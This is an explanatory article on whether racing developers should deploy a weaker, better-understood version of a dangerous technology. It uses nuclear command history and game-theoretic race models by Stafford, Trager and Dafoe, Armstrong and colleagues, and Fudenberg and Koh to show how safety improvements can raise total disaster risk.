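# Releasing a weaker, safer version of a dangerous technology first when developers are racing

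## What is the choice, and why does a race make it hard?

In a technology race, two or more developers (states or companies) each try to be first to build and use a new technology. Some technologies can do great harm when they fail, and the harm may reach everyone in the race and many people outside it. Nuclear weapons are the usual historical example, and much recent writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence (AI). A developer in such a race has to decide when to deploy its technology and in what form.

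*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on races between states, describes three options for a racer. The racer can deploy the strongest version, meaning the most capable one its present knowledge allows. It can deploy a weaker version, which is less capable but which it understands better. Or it can wait, deploying nothing for now while it continues its research.

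The strongest version offers the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of disaster, largely because it is usually the newest. Its developers have had the least time to test it, find out how it fails and work out procedures for running it. Stafford and colleagues quote the analysts Geist and Lohn, who expect a "break-in period" of errors just after AI makes some new military task possible. As developers learn more, last year's strongest version becomes this year's weaker version, just as powerful as before but with fewer unknowns. Under this safety-performance tradeoff, a racer can get more capability at any given moment only by accepting more risk, but over time it can learn to get the same capability with less risk. Stafford and colleagues grant that the best design for winning may sometimes also be the safest in some respects, and claim only that the conflict is common enough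 to be worth studying.

### Readiness against accident in the nuclear arsenal

American nuclear planners faced this tradeoff early. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe an "always-never dilemma". Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons always to be ready for use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authorization. Many measures that helped meet one demand made the other harder to meet.

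President Eisenhower leaned towards "always". In May 1957 he authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without a specific order from him when there was no time, or no way, to get one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explained in their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* that an attack might disrupt communications. Stafford and colleagues treat the decision as a clear case of accepting risk to gain capability, since Eisenhower knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war that nobody intended. Because the order was secret and so could not deter anyone, they also infer that he wanted to improve the odds of winning a war. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, emphasises deterrence more. In Burr's view, Eisenhower could tolerate the risk because he thought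 the Soviet leaders would not make decisions that destroyed their own country.

He did try to limit the risk. Burr describes him tightening draft after draft so that no commander could assume the authority through accident or misinformation, and insisting that only six or seven top commanders read the text. The instructions covered major attacks and lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, commanders whose forces came under attack overseas could strike the attackers, but they could not automatically strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

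President Kennedy moved some way back towards "never" by using the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right number. His first step was close to waiting. The National Security Archive recounts that he and his national security adviser halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. Then, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. This was the broadest of five programmes costed by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. It was expected to cost about $23 million, with installation due to finish in August 1964.

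Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock: stopping a single deranged person, meeting the legal requirements of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and keeping a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. He judged that the available hardware would probably stop the deranged person and would deter the troops, but that it needed more development to give full assurance against seizure. The lock also weakened the "always" side, because a weapon whose code never arrives does not work. Wiesner answered that headquarters could release the codes to the American custodians in the field, which would restore the readiness the weapons already had. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body responsible for nuclear matters, backed the locks but worried about a decision to fit this new equipment to every weapon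 system before anyone had operational experience with it.

Locks and delegation conflict. Delegated authority is meant for when all contact with the president has failed, so, as Feaver and Geers point out, the commander must already have everything needed to issue a valid launch order. Such a commander could make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Yet the two policies coexisted under Kennedy, who ordered the locks and tacitly reaffirmed Eisenhower's instructions to delegate. The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the delegation in 1976, and Feaver and Geers found no public record of whether any of it survives. Declared policy now favours central control. A 2024 Pentagon report, quoted in Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), reaffirms the president as the sole authority over nuclear use.

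The case is an imperfect example of a race in one way, because the weapons already existed and the argument was over the conditions for fielding them. But Stafford and colleagues count operating procedures as well as technical designs as "versions" of a technology. By that definition, an unlocked warhead under delegated command and a locked one under central command are two versions of the same technology.

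### Four things people call a weaker version

The word "weaker" is ambiguous, because people use it for at least four kinds of release. Two lower the technology's capability, and the other two lower only exposure, meaning the number of people and situations that can bring the capability into use. A lock on a warhead, for example, limits who can use it without making it less powerful.

| What the developer releases | Example | What it lowers | How the protection can fail |
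|---|---|---|---|
| A less capable system | A warhead with a smaller yield | Capability, throughout | Whoever holds it improves it |
| A system with one dangerous ability reduced | An AI model trained without material on pathogens | Capability, in one area | Someone teaches it the missing material, or the danger lies in another ability |
| A strong system with safeguards | A warhead with a coded lock | Exposure only | Someone bypasses the lock or obtains the code |
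| A strong system given to few users | Launch authority for six or seven commanders | Exposure only | One of the few misuses it, or someone steals it |

The difference matters most when the disaster begins with a legitimate user. Early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times during the Cold War. If a president had believed one of these reports and released the codes, the locked weapons would have worked at full strength, whereas a smaller warhead does less damage no matter who fires it or why. Limits on exposure are also easy to lift. Wiesner counted this as a merit, and in peacetime it is, but governments are most tempted to hand out the codes when tension is highest.

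In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a version's capability is the chance that deploying it wins the race. Safeguards or a short list of users therefore make a version weaker only when they reduce the racer's chance of winning, for instance because the code to unlock a weapon arrives late. Neither measure helps the developer understand the technology better, just as the owner of a bomb learns nothing about it by putting a lock on it. The racer trades power for knowledge only in the plain case, where it releases a less capable version that it understands better.

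### What a rival changes

A developer with no competitor could wait. It would lose some months of benefit, but it would learn how to deploy the same technology more safely. A competitor makes waiting riskier, because during those months the competitor may win the race or cause the disaster that the cautious developer was waiting to avoid.

These races differ from ordinary commercial ones because a disaster hurts every racer, whichever of them caused it. A racer that holds back protects the others as well as itself, but only its own chance of winning shrinks. Each racer therefore has reason to take more risk than they would all choose together. People in neutral countries also bear part of the danger, but they have no say in how much risk the racers take.

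The first atomic test illustrates this pressure. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans. The calculations behind this fear were flawed, but Stafford and colleagues recount that the physicists kept worrying until the Trinity test of July 1945 and went ahead with it anyway. The bomb programme was motivated partly by fear that Nazi Germany was building a bomb too. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so that fear explains why the programme began better than it explains the decision to test.

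The pressure a racer feels from a rival depends on how much it minds losing to that rival. Race models measure this with a number called enmity, or *e*, where 0 means losing is no worse than winning and 1 means losing is as bad as a disaster. Two friendly states might have an enmity near 0, and bitter enemies one near 1. Suppose a racer is certain to lose unless it takes a gamble that ends in either victory or disaster. It will accept up to a 30% chance of disaster if its enmity is 0.3, and up to 60% if its enmity is 0.6. As long as *e* is below 1, every racer would rather lose than have the disaster happen.

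The predicted outcome in these models is an equilibrium, a set of strategies (one for each racer) in which no racer would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every racer. Two racers may both prefer waiting together to deploying together, but if either would gain by deploying while the other waits, mutual waiting is not an equilibrium and neither can count on it.

### An early race model, and what it leaves out

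*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report that became a journal article in 2016, applied these ideas to AI. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (the Greek letter mu), and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

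The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. Suppose all teams have settled on the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning, as against watching a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it, since a rival's project succeeds with probability *s* and that success costs the team *e*. The gain is therefore *d* × *s* × *e*/μ. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that event it has now made disaster more likely by *d*, which costs it *d*/*n*. Teams go on shaving their precautions until gain and cost are equal, and that happens at

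*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

with complete safety whenever μ is at least *e* × *n*.

When μ = 1, the formula gives a much higher chance of disaster with more teams or more enmity. With enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

Disaster is more likely when teams know about capabilities than when they don't. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows any capability. The chance of disaster is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. The rule that more teams mean more danger also has an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak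 ones take the risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

The model doesn't include the passage of time, however. Each team sets its safety once and its capability never changes, so no team can wait a year, learn, and then deploy the same system at lower risk. In the race, safety only puts a team at a disadvantage. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a dynamic process could replace the jump to equilibrium, but they judge the simple model enough for useful insights. That seems fair for the question of how far racers will cut their precautions.

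A model in which each team picks a safety level doesn't capture the choice facing a racer that already has a weaker version. In that model, every winning project ends in success or disaster, so no attempt can fail harmlessly and leave the race open. Only the winner's precautions count, so a team that is behind cannot cause a disaster with a hasty attempt of its own. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, knowledge can grow from one period to the next, and in every period each racer chooses between the strongest version, a weaker one and waiting.

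## When does a racer choose the weaker version?

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a racer deploys the weaker version when that version is safe enough to be a better choice than waiting, and the strongest version's extra chance of winning doesn't justify its danger. How safe the weaker version must be depends on how much the racer minds losing and on what it expects its rival to do.

The 2022 working paper is marked "Preliminary" on its title page, and no finished version seems to have followed. Fudenberg and Koh still cite the 2022 draft in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, their September 2026 paper on competing AI firms, and thank Dafoe for helpful conversations.

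### The rules of the race

Two racers each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and more knowledge allows more capability. At the start of each period, both racers see both levels, then simultaneously choose what to deploy, if anything. If the period ends with no winner and no disaster, each racer below level 3 has a chance α of moving up one level, independently of the other. Neither can raise α by spending more, because Stafford and colleagues wanted to study the decision to deploy separately from the decision to invest.

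A racer can deploy at any capability up to its knowledge level. At level 2, it can deploy the strongest version (capability 2), deploy the weaker version (capability 1), or wait. At level 1, it has no weaker version, so it can only deploy at capability 1 or wait. A level 2 racer's weaker version is as capable as a level 1 racer's best version, but safer.

A racer deploys the technology by building it and trying to gain a decisive advantage with it, for example by mass-producing autonomous drones and threatening its rival with them. The attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or settle nothing. It may settle nothing because the design has a flaw, the rival has a good defence or the rival refuses to be intimidated.

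The chance of a disaster depends only on the gap between what the racer knows and what it deploys. A racer that deploys at the limit of its knowledge faces the full risk, δ0 (delta-zero), and one that deploys one level below that limit faces a smaller partial risk, δ1. The chance of an inconclusive attempt depends only on capability, and falls from σ1 (sigma-one) at capability 1 to σ2 at capability 2. The remaining probability is the chance of winning.

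For a racer at level 2 that gets to make its attempt, the example in this section uses these chances:

| Choice | Wins | Causes a disaster | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest version | 70% | 25% (δ0) | 5% (σ2) |
| Weaker version | 45% | 5% (δ1) | 50% (σ1) |
| Waiting | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Stafford and colleagues use the same values of σ1, σ2 and δ1 in their charts of how risk varies. The charts vary δ0 from 5% to 50%, which includes the 25% used here. They also require the strongest version to have the better chance of winning, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to accept its risk. This means σ1 − σ2 (0.45 here) must exceed δ0 − δ1 (0.20 here).

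When both racers deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides the order. The second racer's attempt counts only if the first doesn't decide the outcome. A racer can therefore prevent its rival from causing a disaster by winning first, which gives it another reason to hurry, besides wanting to win. Stafford and colleagues expect that dropping this ordering rule would change little, because winning now would still prevent any disaster the rival might cause later.

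A racer at level 3, by contrast, has mastered the technology, so its attempts never fail and never cause a disaster. It deploys at once and beats any rival with less knowledge, because the more capable version goes first. If both racers reach level 3 in the same period, the coin toss decides the winner. The chance to finish safely this way is the reason to wait. Perfect safety at level 3 is a generous assumption, and Stafford and colleagues also solve a version of the model without it.

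The winner receives 0, the loser receives −*e*, and a disaster gives both racers −1. A race that never ended would give each racer something between 0 and −*e*, but this cannot happen in equilibrium because a racer at level 3 always deploys. The enmity scale comes from Armstrong and colleagues. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model, adds 1 to every payoff, so winning gives 1, losing gives 1 − *e* and a disaster gives 0.

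The payoffs include no penalty for delay, so winning fifty periods from now is worth as much as winning now. A racer therefore never deploys out of impatience, and without a rival it would always wait for level 3.

To predict behaviour, Stafford and colleagues look for equilibria in which both racers follow the same strategy, neither randomises, and each responds only to current knowledge levels and not to anything its rival did earlier. Game theorists call strategies that ignore the past in this way Markov strategies. Some races have several such equilibria, in which case the paper reports the one with the lowest total disaster risk.

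### Two racers at level 2

The simplest case to work through is a tie at level 2, with each racer one step from mastery. Here enmity is 0.3, the lower of the two values in the paper's charts, and progress is so slow that the racers could make many attempts before either learned anything new. The arithmetic below was done by hand from the rules above. Stafford and colleagues report only one condition in it, which is noted where it comes up.

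If both racers wait, nothing happens until one of them reaches level 3 and wins. The total disaster risk is zero. Each racer loses half the time, so its expected value is −*e*/2, or −0.15, regardless of the speed of progress.

If both always deploy the weaker version, they make attempt after attempt until one of them settles the race. Half of all attempts settle it, and a tenth of those are disasters (5% out of 50%). So the total disaster risk is

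δ1 / (1 − σ1) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%.

The race takes two attempts on average, so the chance of disaster is 10%, double the risk of a single attempt. Each racer also has a 45% chance of losing and a 45% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is −0.1 − 0.45 × 0.3 = −0.235.

If both racers always deploy the strongest version, the same reasoning gives a total risk of δ0 / (1 − σ2) = 0.25 / 0.95, or about 26%. This is barely higher than the 25% risk of a single attempt, because the first attempt nearly always ends the race. Each racer's expected payoff is −0.374.

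Each of these plans is an equilibrium only if neither racer can gain by breaking it. The table below shows what a racer expects if both have settled on a plan and that racer departs from it for one period before returning. Checking one period is enough because, by a standard result in game theory, if a racer can't gain from any single departure, it can't gain from a longer series of them either.

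| What this racer does now | Both plan to wait | Both plan to deploy the weaker version | Both plan to deploy the strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | −0.150 | −0.303 | −0.479 |
| Deploys the weaker version | −0.125 | −0.235 | −0.472 |
| Deploys the strongest version | −0.258 | −0.265 | −0.374 |

A plan is an equilibrium if following it gives the best number in its column, meaning the one closest to zero. Deploying the weaker version and deploying the strongest are both equilibria, but waiting is not.

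### Why neither racer waits

Suppose both racers plan to wait, but one deploys the weaker version just once. That racer has a 45% chance of winning immediately, for a payoff of 0, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster, for a payoff of −1. The other half of the time, nothing happens and it goes back to waiting, which is worth −0.15. Its expected payoff is −0.05 − 0.5 × 0.15 = −0.125, which is better than the −0.15 it would get by waiting.

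Waiting withstands this temptation only if

*e*(1 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1.

Stafford and colleagues do report this condition. In the cases covered by one of their propositions, it marks the threshold below which the least risky equilibrium has no risk of disaster. The condition comes from comparing waiting with deploying. A racer that waits has an even chance of eventually losing the race, which gives it an average loss of *e*/2. Attempting the weaker version has a 1 − σ1 chance of settling the race now and avoiding that loss, so the expected saving is (1 − σ1) × *e*/2 = 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. This is larger than the added chance of disaster, δ1 = 0.05, so the racer deploys.

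Dividing both sides by 2(1 − σ1) shows that both racers will wait only if the weaker version's total disaster risk is at least half the enmity. As the previous section showed, a racer certain to lose would accept a disaster risk of up to *e*, so one with an even chance of losing would accept up to *e*/2, which is 15% here. The weaker version's total risk is 10%, so releasing it is well worth the gamble. With these risks, enmity would have to be 0.2 or less for both racers to wait.

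The strongest version has to fail the same test. Waiting withstands it if

δ0 ≥ (*e*/2)(1 − σ2),

which in the example means that 0.25 must be at least 0.1425. It is, by a wide margin. An attempt with the strongest version would almost certainly spare the racer its even chance of losing, but it would do so at a 25% risk of disaster. A racer whose rival is waiting would expect −0.258 from such an attempt, far worse than −0.15. So the temptation to stop waiting comes entirely from the weaker version.

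Neither inequality contains α. In a tie, both racers are equally close to safety, so faster progress makes one of them win sooner without changing either racer's chance of winning. Tied racers are therefore no more patient when safety is only a few periods away.

### Why neither moves on to the strongest version

Once one racer deploys the weaker version, the other has no reason to keep waiting. If it waits another period, it faces a 5% chance that its rival causes a disaster and a 45% chance that its rival wins. Its expected payoff from waiting is −0.303, compared with −0.235 if it deploys too.

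When progress is slow, a racer that never deploys doesn't make the race safer unless its rival also holds back. Half of all attempts to deploy the weaker version settle the race, and a tenth of those end in disaster, whoever makes the attempt. The total risk of disaster is therefore 10% whether one racer keeps deploying the weaker version or both do. A racer that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without reducing that risk.

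The racer stays with the weaker version because switching to the strongest would lower its expected payoff from −0.235 to −0.265. Switching would guarantee it the first shot, which it now gets only half the time, and that shot would win 70% of the time. Its chance of eventually losing would fall from 45% to about 3%, which would raise its expected payoff by about 0.125 at an enmity of 0.3. But the total chance of disaster would rise from 10% to 25.5%, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.155.

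A racer gives up only 0.030 by deploying the strongest version when its rival has already deployed something, compared with 0.108 when the rival is waiting. The rival's deployment worsens the racer's prospects, so the racer has less reason to be careful. The next section shows how far the risk of the strongest version can fall before racers switch to it.

The result doesn't require extremely slow progress. With α at 0.25, the value in most of the paper's charts, a racer sometimes reaches level 3 before any attempt has settled the race. The total disaster risk from the weaker version is then about 8.7% rather than 10%. Waiting still doesn't work, and a racer still doesn't benefit from switching to the strongest version.

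### A second, more dangerous equilibrium

The right-hand column of the table shows that both racers deploying the strongest version is also an equilibrium. A racer that expects its rival to deploy the strongest version gets −0.374 by doing the same, −0.472 by deploying the weaker version and −0.479 by waiting. Caution does little good here because the rival goes first, and there is a 95% chance that the race is over by the time the cautious racer gets its turn.

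The claim that this race settles on the weaker version, with a 10% risk of disaster, assumes that the racers coordinate on the less dangerous of two equilibria. Stafford and colleagues concede that real racers may fail to coordinate, and they describe their results as best-case scenarios. In their computations, the gap between the best and worst equilibrium is widest when the incentive to cut corners is moderate, because racers then hold back only if they expect their rivals to do the same. The example is a race of this kind. Its two equilibria differ by 16 percentage points in disaster risk, even though the technology and the racers' preferences are the same in both.

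Suppose each racer had to pick one version and stick with it until the race ended. A racer should then pick the weaker version, as the better equilibrium requires, only if it is at least 77% sure that its rival will do the same. If it picks the weaker version and its rival picks the strongest, it expects −0.474, instead of the −0.374 it would expect from matching its rival. If it picks the strongest and its rival picks the weaker, it expects −0.266 instead of −0.235. It therefore loses about three times as much by wrongly trusting its rival as by wrongly distrusting it.

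That is a lot of confidence for adversaries to have in each other. In the model, each racer knows exactly how much its rival knows but has to guess what the rival will deploy. The prediction that equal racers choose the weaker version is best read as meaning that they can sustain that choice once each expects it of the other. The model's rules don't explain how they would come to expect it.

### Why both would have been better off waiting

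Even the better equilibrium leaves both racers worse off than waiting would have, at −0.235 each instead of −0.15. Deploying cannot raise both racers' chances of winning, since only one of them can win. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing. If both deploy the weaker version, each of those chances falls to 45%, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster, the worst outcome on the scale.

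Each racer has a good reason to stop waiting, because the first to do so gains 0.025 from a single attempt. That attempt leaves its rival worse off by 0.11, more than four times as much, because it risks a disaster and makes the rival more likely to lose. Stafford and colleagues add that this result doesn't depend on the danger being shared. Even if a disaster harmed only the racer that caused it, the harm a winner does to a loser could push both to take risks they would gladly have ruled out with a binding promise.

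Some heads of AI companies have described a similar position. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

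Such remarks could come from either of two kinds of race that Fudenberg and Koh distinguish. In the first, a firm would stop if its rival stopped, so the firms need only enough information and trust to stop together. In the second, a firm would continue even if its rival stopped. The example is of the second kind, because each racer sincerely prefers that both wait but would still deploy the weaker version if it knew for certain that the other was waiting. Knowing the rival's intentions would not be enough to make the racers wait, and they would need some way to punish a racer that broke an agreement to do so.

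The restriction to Markov strategies rules out such punishment, because racers who ignore the past cannot respond to a broken promise. Without that restriction, each racer in the example could wait as long as the other does, but answer any attempt by deploying the weaker version from then on. A racer that makes an attempt would then expect −0.05 − 0.5 × 0.235 = −0.1675, which is worse than the −0.15 it gets by waiting, so waiting becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise shows that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now.

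But the threat works only if each racer can see the other's attempts, including the ones that fail. It also weakens as progress speeds up, since one racer may reach level 3 and end the race before the punishment has done much harm. With α at 0.25, breaking the truce is worth −0.146, slightly better than keeping it. The racers would then have to threaten each other with the strongest version. That threat is credible, because deploying the strongest version is itself an equilibrium, and it would be enough to keep both waiting. But if one racer broke the truce anyway and its attempt didn't settle the race, carrying out the threat would expose both to about a 15% risk of disaster, even allowing for the chance that one reached level 3 first.

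## How does the risk of each version change the outcome?

The example so far kept the risk of a single attempt at 25% for the strongest version and 5% for the weaker one. If researchers make one of these versions safer, the direct effect is that a racer that keeps deploying it will cause fewer disasters. But the racer may also switch to a more dangerous version because that version is now safer than it was, which is called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues distinguish this from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because the harm now falls on someone else. In their model, risk compensation can outweigh the direct effect, so that a safer technology makes disaster more likely.

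### Making the strongest version safer

A small improvement in safety can more than double the total disaster risk. With the same two tied racers, enmity at 0.3, and very slow progress, the racers can still settle on the weaker version when the full risk δ0 is 23%, and the total disaster risk is 10%. If researchers cut δ0 to 21%, the weaker version stops being an equilibrium. Waiting isn't one at either level, so both racers deploy the strongest version, and the total disaster risk rises to 0.21 / 0.95, or about 22%.

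A racer does better to break the plan and try the strongest version when the full risk, δ0, is below about 22%. If it sticks with the weaker version, it expects a loss of 0.235. If it tries the strongest version once instead, it expects a loss of δ0 from disaster, plus about 0.015 from the one-in-twenty chance that the attempt leaves the race undecided and the rival gets its turn. The two losses are equal when δ0 is about 0.235 − 0.015 = 0.22.

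In this case the direct effect is zero, because nobody was using the version that became safer. If the racers had been deploying the strongest version all along, the same improvement would have lowered the total risk from about 24% to 22%. Once they have switched to it, further improvements do help, but δ0 has to fall below 9.5% before the total drops below the original 10%. The change also leaves the racers worse off, lowering each one's expected payoff from −0.235 to −0.338.

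Proposition 1 of the paper states the general pattern for a tie. Suppose the partial risk δ1 is low enough and the weaker version's inconclusive chance σ1 is in a middle range. Then there is a threshold for δ0 with two properties:

- Below the threshold, the total disaster risk rises steadily with δ0.
- At the threshold, the total drops to a constant and stays there however dangerous the strongest version becomes.

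In the example, the total climbs to about 23%, drops to 10% when δ0 reaches 22%, and remains at 10%.

These totals are for the least risky equilibrium. Racers who had settled on the more dangerous equilibrium, in which both deploy the strongest version, would benefit from the cut from 23% to 21%. So the same safety research can raise or lower the danger, depending on what the racers expected of each other.

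### The same pattern when one racer is ahead

Stafford and colleagues illustrate the effect with two charts of a race in which the leader is at knowledge level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Progress is faster than in the tied example, with α at 0.25. In the first chart, enmity is 0.3. As the full risk increases, the racers' behaviour changes at about 17% and again at about 20%. The paper plots the total disaster risk but doesn't list the values, so those in the last column below were calculated from the model's rules.

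| Full risk (δ0) | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to about 17% | Strongest version | Its only version | Strongest version | Rises from 5% to 18% |
| About 17% to 20% | Weaker version | Waits | Strongest version | 9% to 10% |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Weaker version | 4% |

When the risk of the full version reaches about 17%, the laggard stops deploying, because that is its only version and it is no longer worth the risk. The leader no longer has to compete with the laggard, so it switches to the weaker version, which halves the total risk.

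The change at about 20% is odder, because the leader switches from the weaker version to waiting even though the weaker version is exactly as risky as before. Stafford and colleagues explain that the leader now expects both sides to settle on the weaker version, rather than the strongest, if the laggard catches up. That makes a tie less dangerous, so the leader is willing to wait and risk one. More than half the time, the leader masters the technology before the laggard catches up, and then nobody takes any risk.

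The bottom row has the lowest total in the table. Even if researchers made the strongest version as safe as the weaker one, at 5%, the total would be slightly above 5%. No reduction in the strongest version's risk within the range of this chart would give a total as low as the 4% that results from leaving it dangerous.

The second chart uses a higher enmity of 0.6. Losing is worse for the racers, so they accept more risk before holding back. The same calculation moves the switch points to about 31% and 34%, and the highest total risk is about 33%. The leader also keeps deploying the weaker version no matter how risky the strongest version becomes, which leaves a total risk of about 8%.

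In this model, less enmity never raises the total risk, but it makes safety work on the strongest version more likely to backfire. For example, safety work might cut that version's risk (δ0) from 25% to 15%. With enmity at 0.6, the racers were already deploying their strongest versions, so the total risk falls from about 27% to 16%. With enmity at 0.3, they had been holding those versions back, but the cut leads them to deploy, and the total risk rises from 4% to 16%.

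### Making the weaker version safer

The partial risk δ1 matters differently because it affects whether racers wait at all. The table uses the earlier case of tied racers with slow progress and enmity at 0.3, with the full risk fixed at 18%. It gives the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest total disaster risk at three values of δ1.

| Partial risk (δ1) | What both racers do | Total disaster risk | Each racer's expected payoff |
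|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Wait | 0% | −0.150 |
| 5% | Deploy the strongest version | About 19% | −0.311 |
| 1% | Deploy the weaker version | 2% | −0.167 |

By the previous section's condition, the racers will keep waiting as long as δ1 is at least 7.5%. Just below that threshold, though, they won't stick to a plan to deploy the weaker version either. If δ1 were 5% and both planned to deploy it, each would expect to lose 0.235. Trying the strongest version once would lower a racer's expected loss to about 0.195, so each would switch. The plan to deploy the weaker version holds only when δ1 is below about 2.5%, because the race is then safe enough that going first isn't worth an 18% chance of disaster.

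When the weaker version's risk is between 2.5% and 7.5%, it is safe enough to stop developers from waiting but too dangerous to keep them from choosing the strongest version. Nobody deploys the weaker version in this range, yet reducing its risk from 8% to 5% raises the total risk from zero to 19%.

The width of this range depends on the full risk of the strongest version. At 25%, the value in the original example, the range shrinks to between about 6.9% and 7.5%, because the strongest version is then much less tempting. Reducing the weaker version's risk from 8% to 5% would still end the waiting, but the racers could settle on the weaker version, with a total risk of 10%.

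### What this means for safety research

Based on the model, Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to delay sharing safety research on the most powerful version until the research has made that version much safer. They also suggest that researchers might do more good by improving a less powerful version, so that states use it instead of the more dangerous one. They give the same warning to governments considering sharing safety methods with a rival.

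Their main example is the fully autonomous weapon. They say the major military powers have held back from fielding such weapons for fear that, without a human in the loop, a mistake could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. Some experts expect automated weapons to eventually make fewer errors than people. Before then, partial progress could persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to field, even though the remaining risk is still large.

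The advice to hold back small gains is wrong if the racers are already deploying the strongest version, because every improvement then makes the outcome safer. A researcher who doesn't know which version they are using can compare how publishing would change the risk in each case. In the tied example, publishing the cut from 23% to 21% lowers total risk by about 2 percentage points if the racers already use the strongest version, and raises it by about 12 if they use the weaker one. Publishing is therefore safer only if the researcher is at least 85% sure that the racers already use the strongest. For a cut from 23% to 12%, the researcher needs to be only about 19% sure. This supports treating small and large gains differently, but the choice still depends heavily on a guess about what the racers are doing.

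Stafford and colleagues warn about small safety gains on the strongest version, but in the model, small gains on the weaker one are as much of a concern. Making the weaker version safer helps racers who are deploying the strongest version, provided that the improvement is large enough to make them switch. In the table above, cutting the weaker version's risk from 5% to 1% lowers the total from 19% to 2%, while cutting it to 3% doesn't change the total. If racers are waiting, though, any improvement that ends the waiting adds risk, even if the weaker version is very safe.

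A related model suggests that outright reversals may be rare. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive version of a model that Trager, Stafford and Dafoe built with two other researchers, in which companies choose from a range of performance levels. Competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough, because companies use it to build more capable systems at the old level of risk. For the total risk to rise, the breakthrough has to carry over to every level of performance, and a particular mathematical rule has to decide who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

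Part of the difference probably comes from the number of versions on offer. A racer with a range of versions can respond to a small improvement by becoming slightly bolder. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a racer has only two versions, so it can respond only by switching from one to the other. Real developers have more than two options, which makes the sudden jumps in the charts less believable than the general tendency. In both models, the companies that benefit most from safety research are those that were already pushing performance as far as they could, because they have little room left to offset the safety gains by pushing it further.

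Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more encouraging result about the speed of safety research. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, and disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The paper studies two equilibria, one in which both firms race and one in which both pace themselves. When exceeding the threshold is not very dangerous, only the racing equilibrium exists. When it is very dangerous, only the pacing one does, and in between both are possible. This agrees with Stafford and colleagues' result that making recklessness less dangerous encourages it. But a faster-rising threshold favours pacing, because a firm that stays within it can grow faster and earn more without taking any risk.

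Safety research can therefore affect a race in two ways. It can make going beyond what developers understand less dangerous, which rewards the firm that does so, or it can extend what they understand, which rewards the firm that stays within it. Much real research presumably does some of both. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the benefit is limited, since racing can remain an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop.

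### When racers misjudge the risk

This assumes that racers know δ0 and δ1. In practice, they choose what to deploy based on the risks they believe in, which may differ from the true risks that affect the outcome. Suppose the strongest version's true risk stays at 23%, but a flawed test convinces both tied racers that it has fallen to 21%. They switch to the strongest version and face a total risk of 24%, with no direct benefit to offset it. If instead the risk really falls to 21% but they still believe it is 23%, they can keep to the weaker version, and the total risk stays at 10%.

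Developers' estimates of risk sometimes change even when the technology hasn't. In its system card for two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Such an incident can make a developer more careful without making any system more dangerous. A reassuring test can make a developer less careful even though the system is no safer, so a mistaken one is worse than no test if it persuades a developer in the race to deploy.

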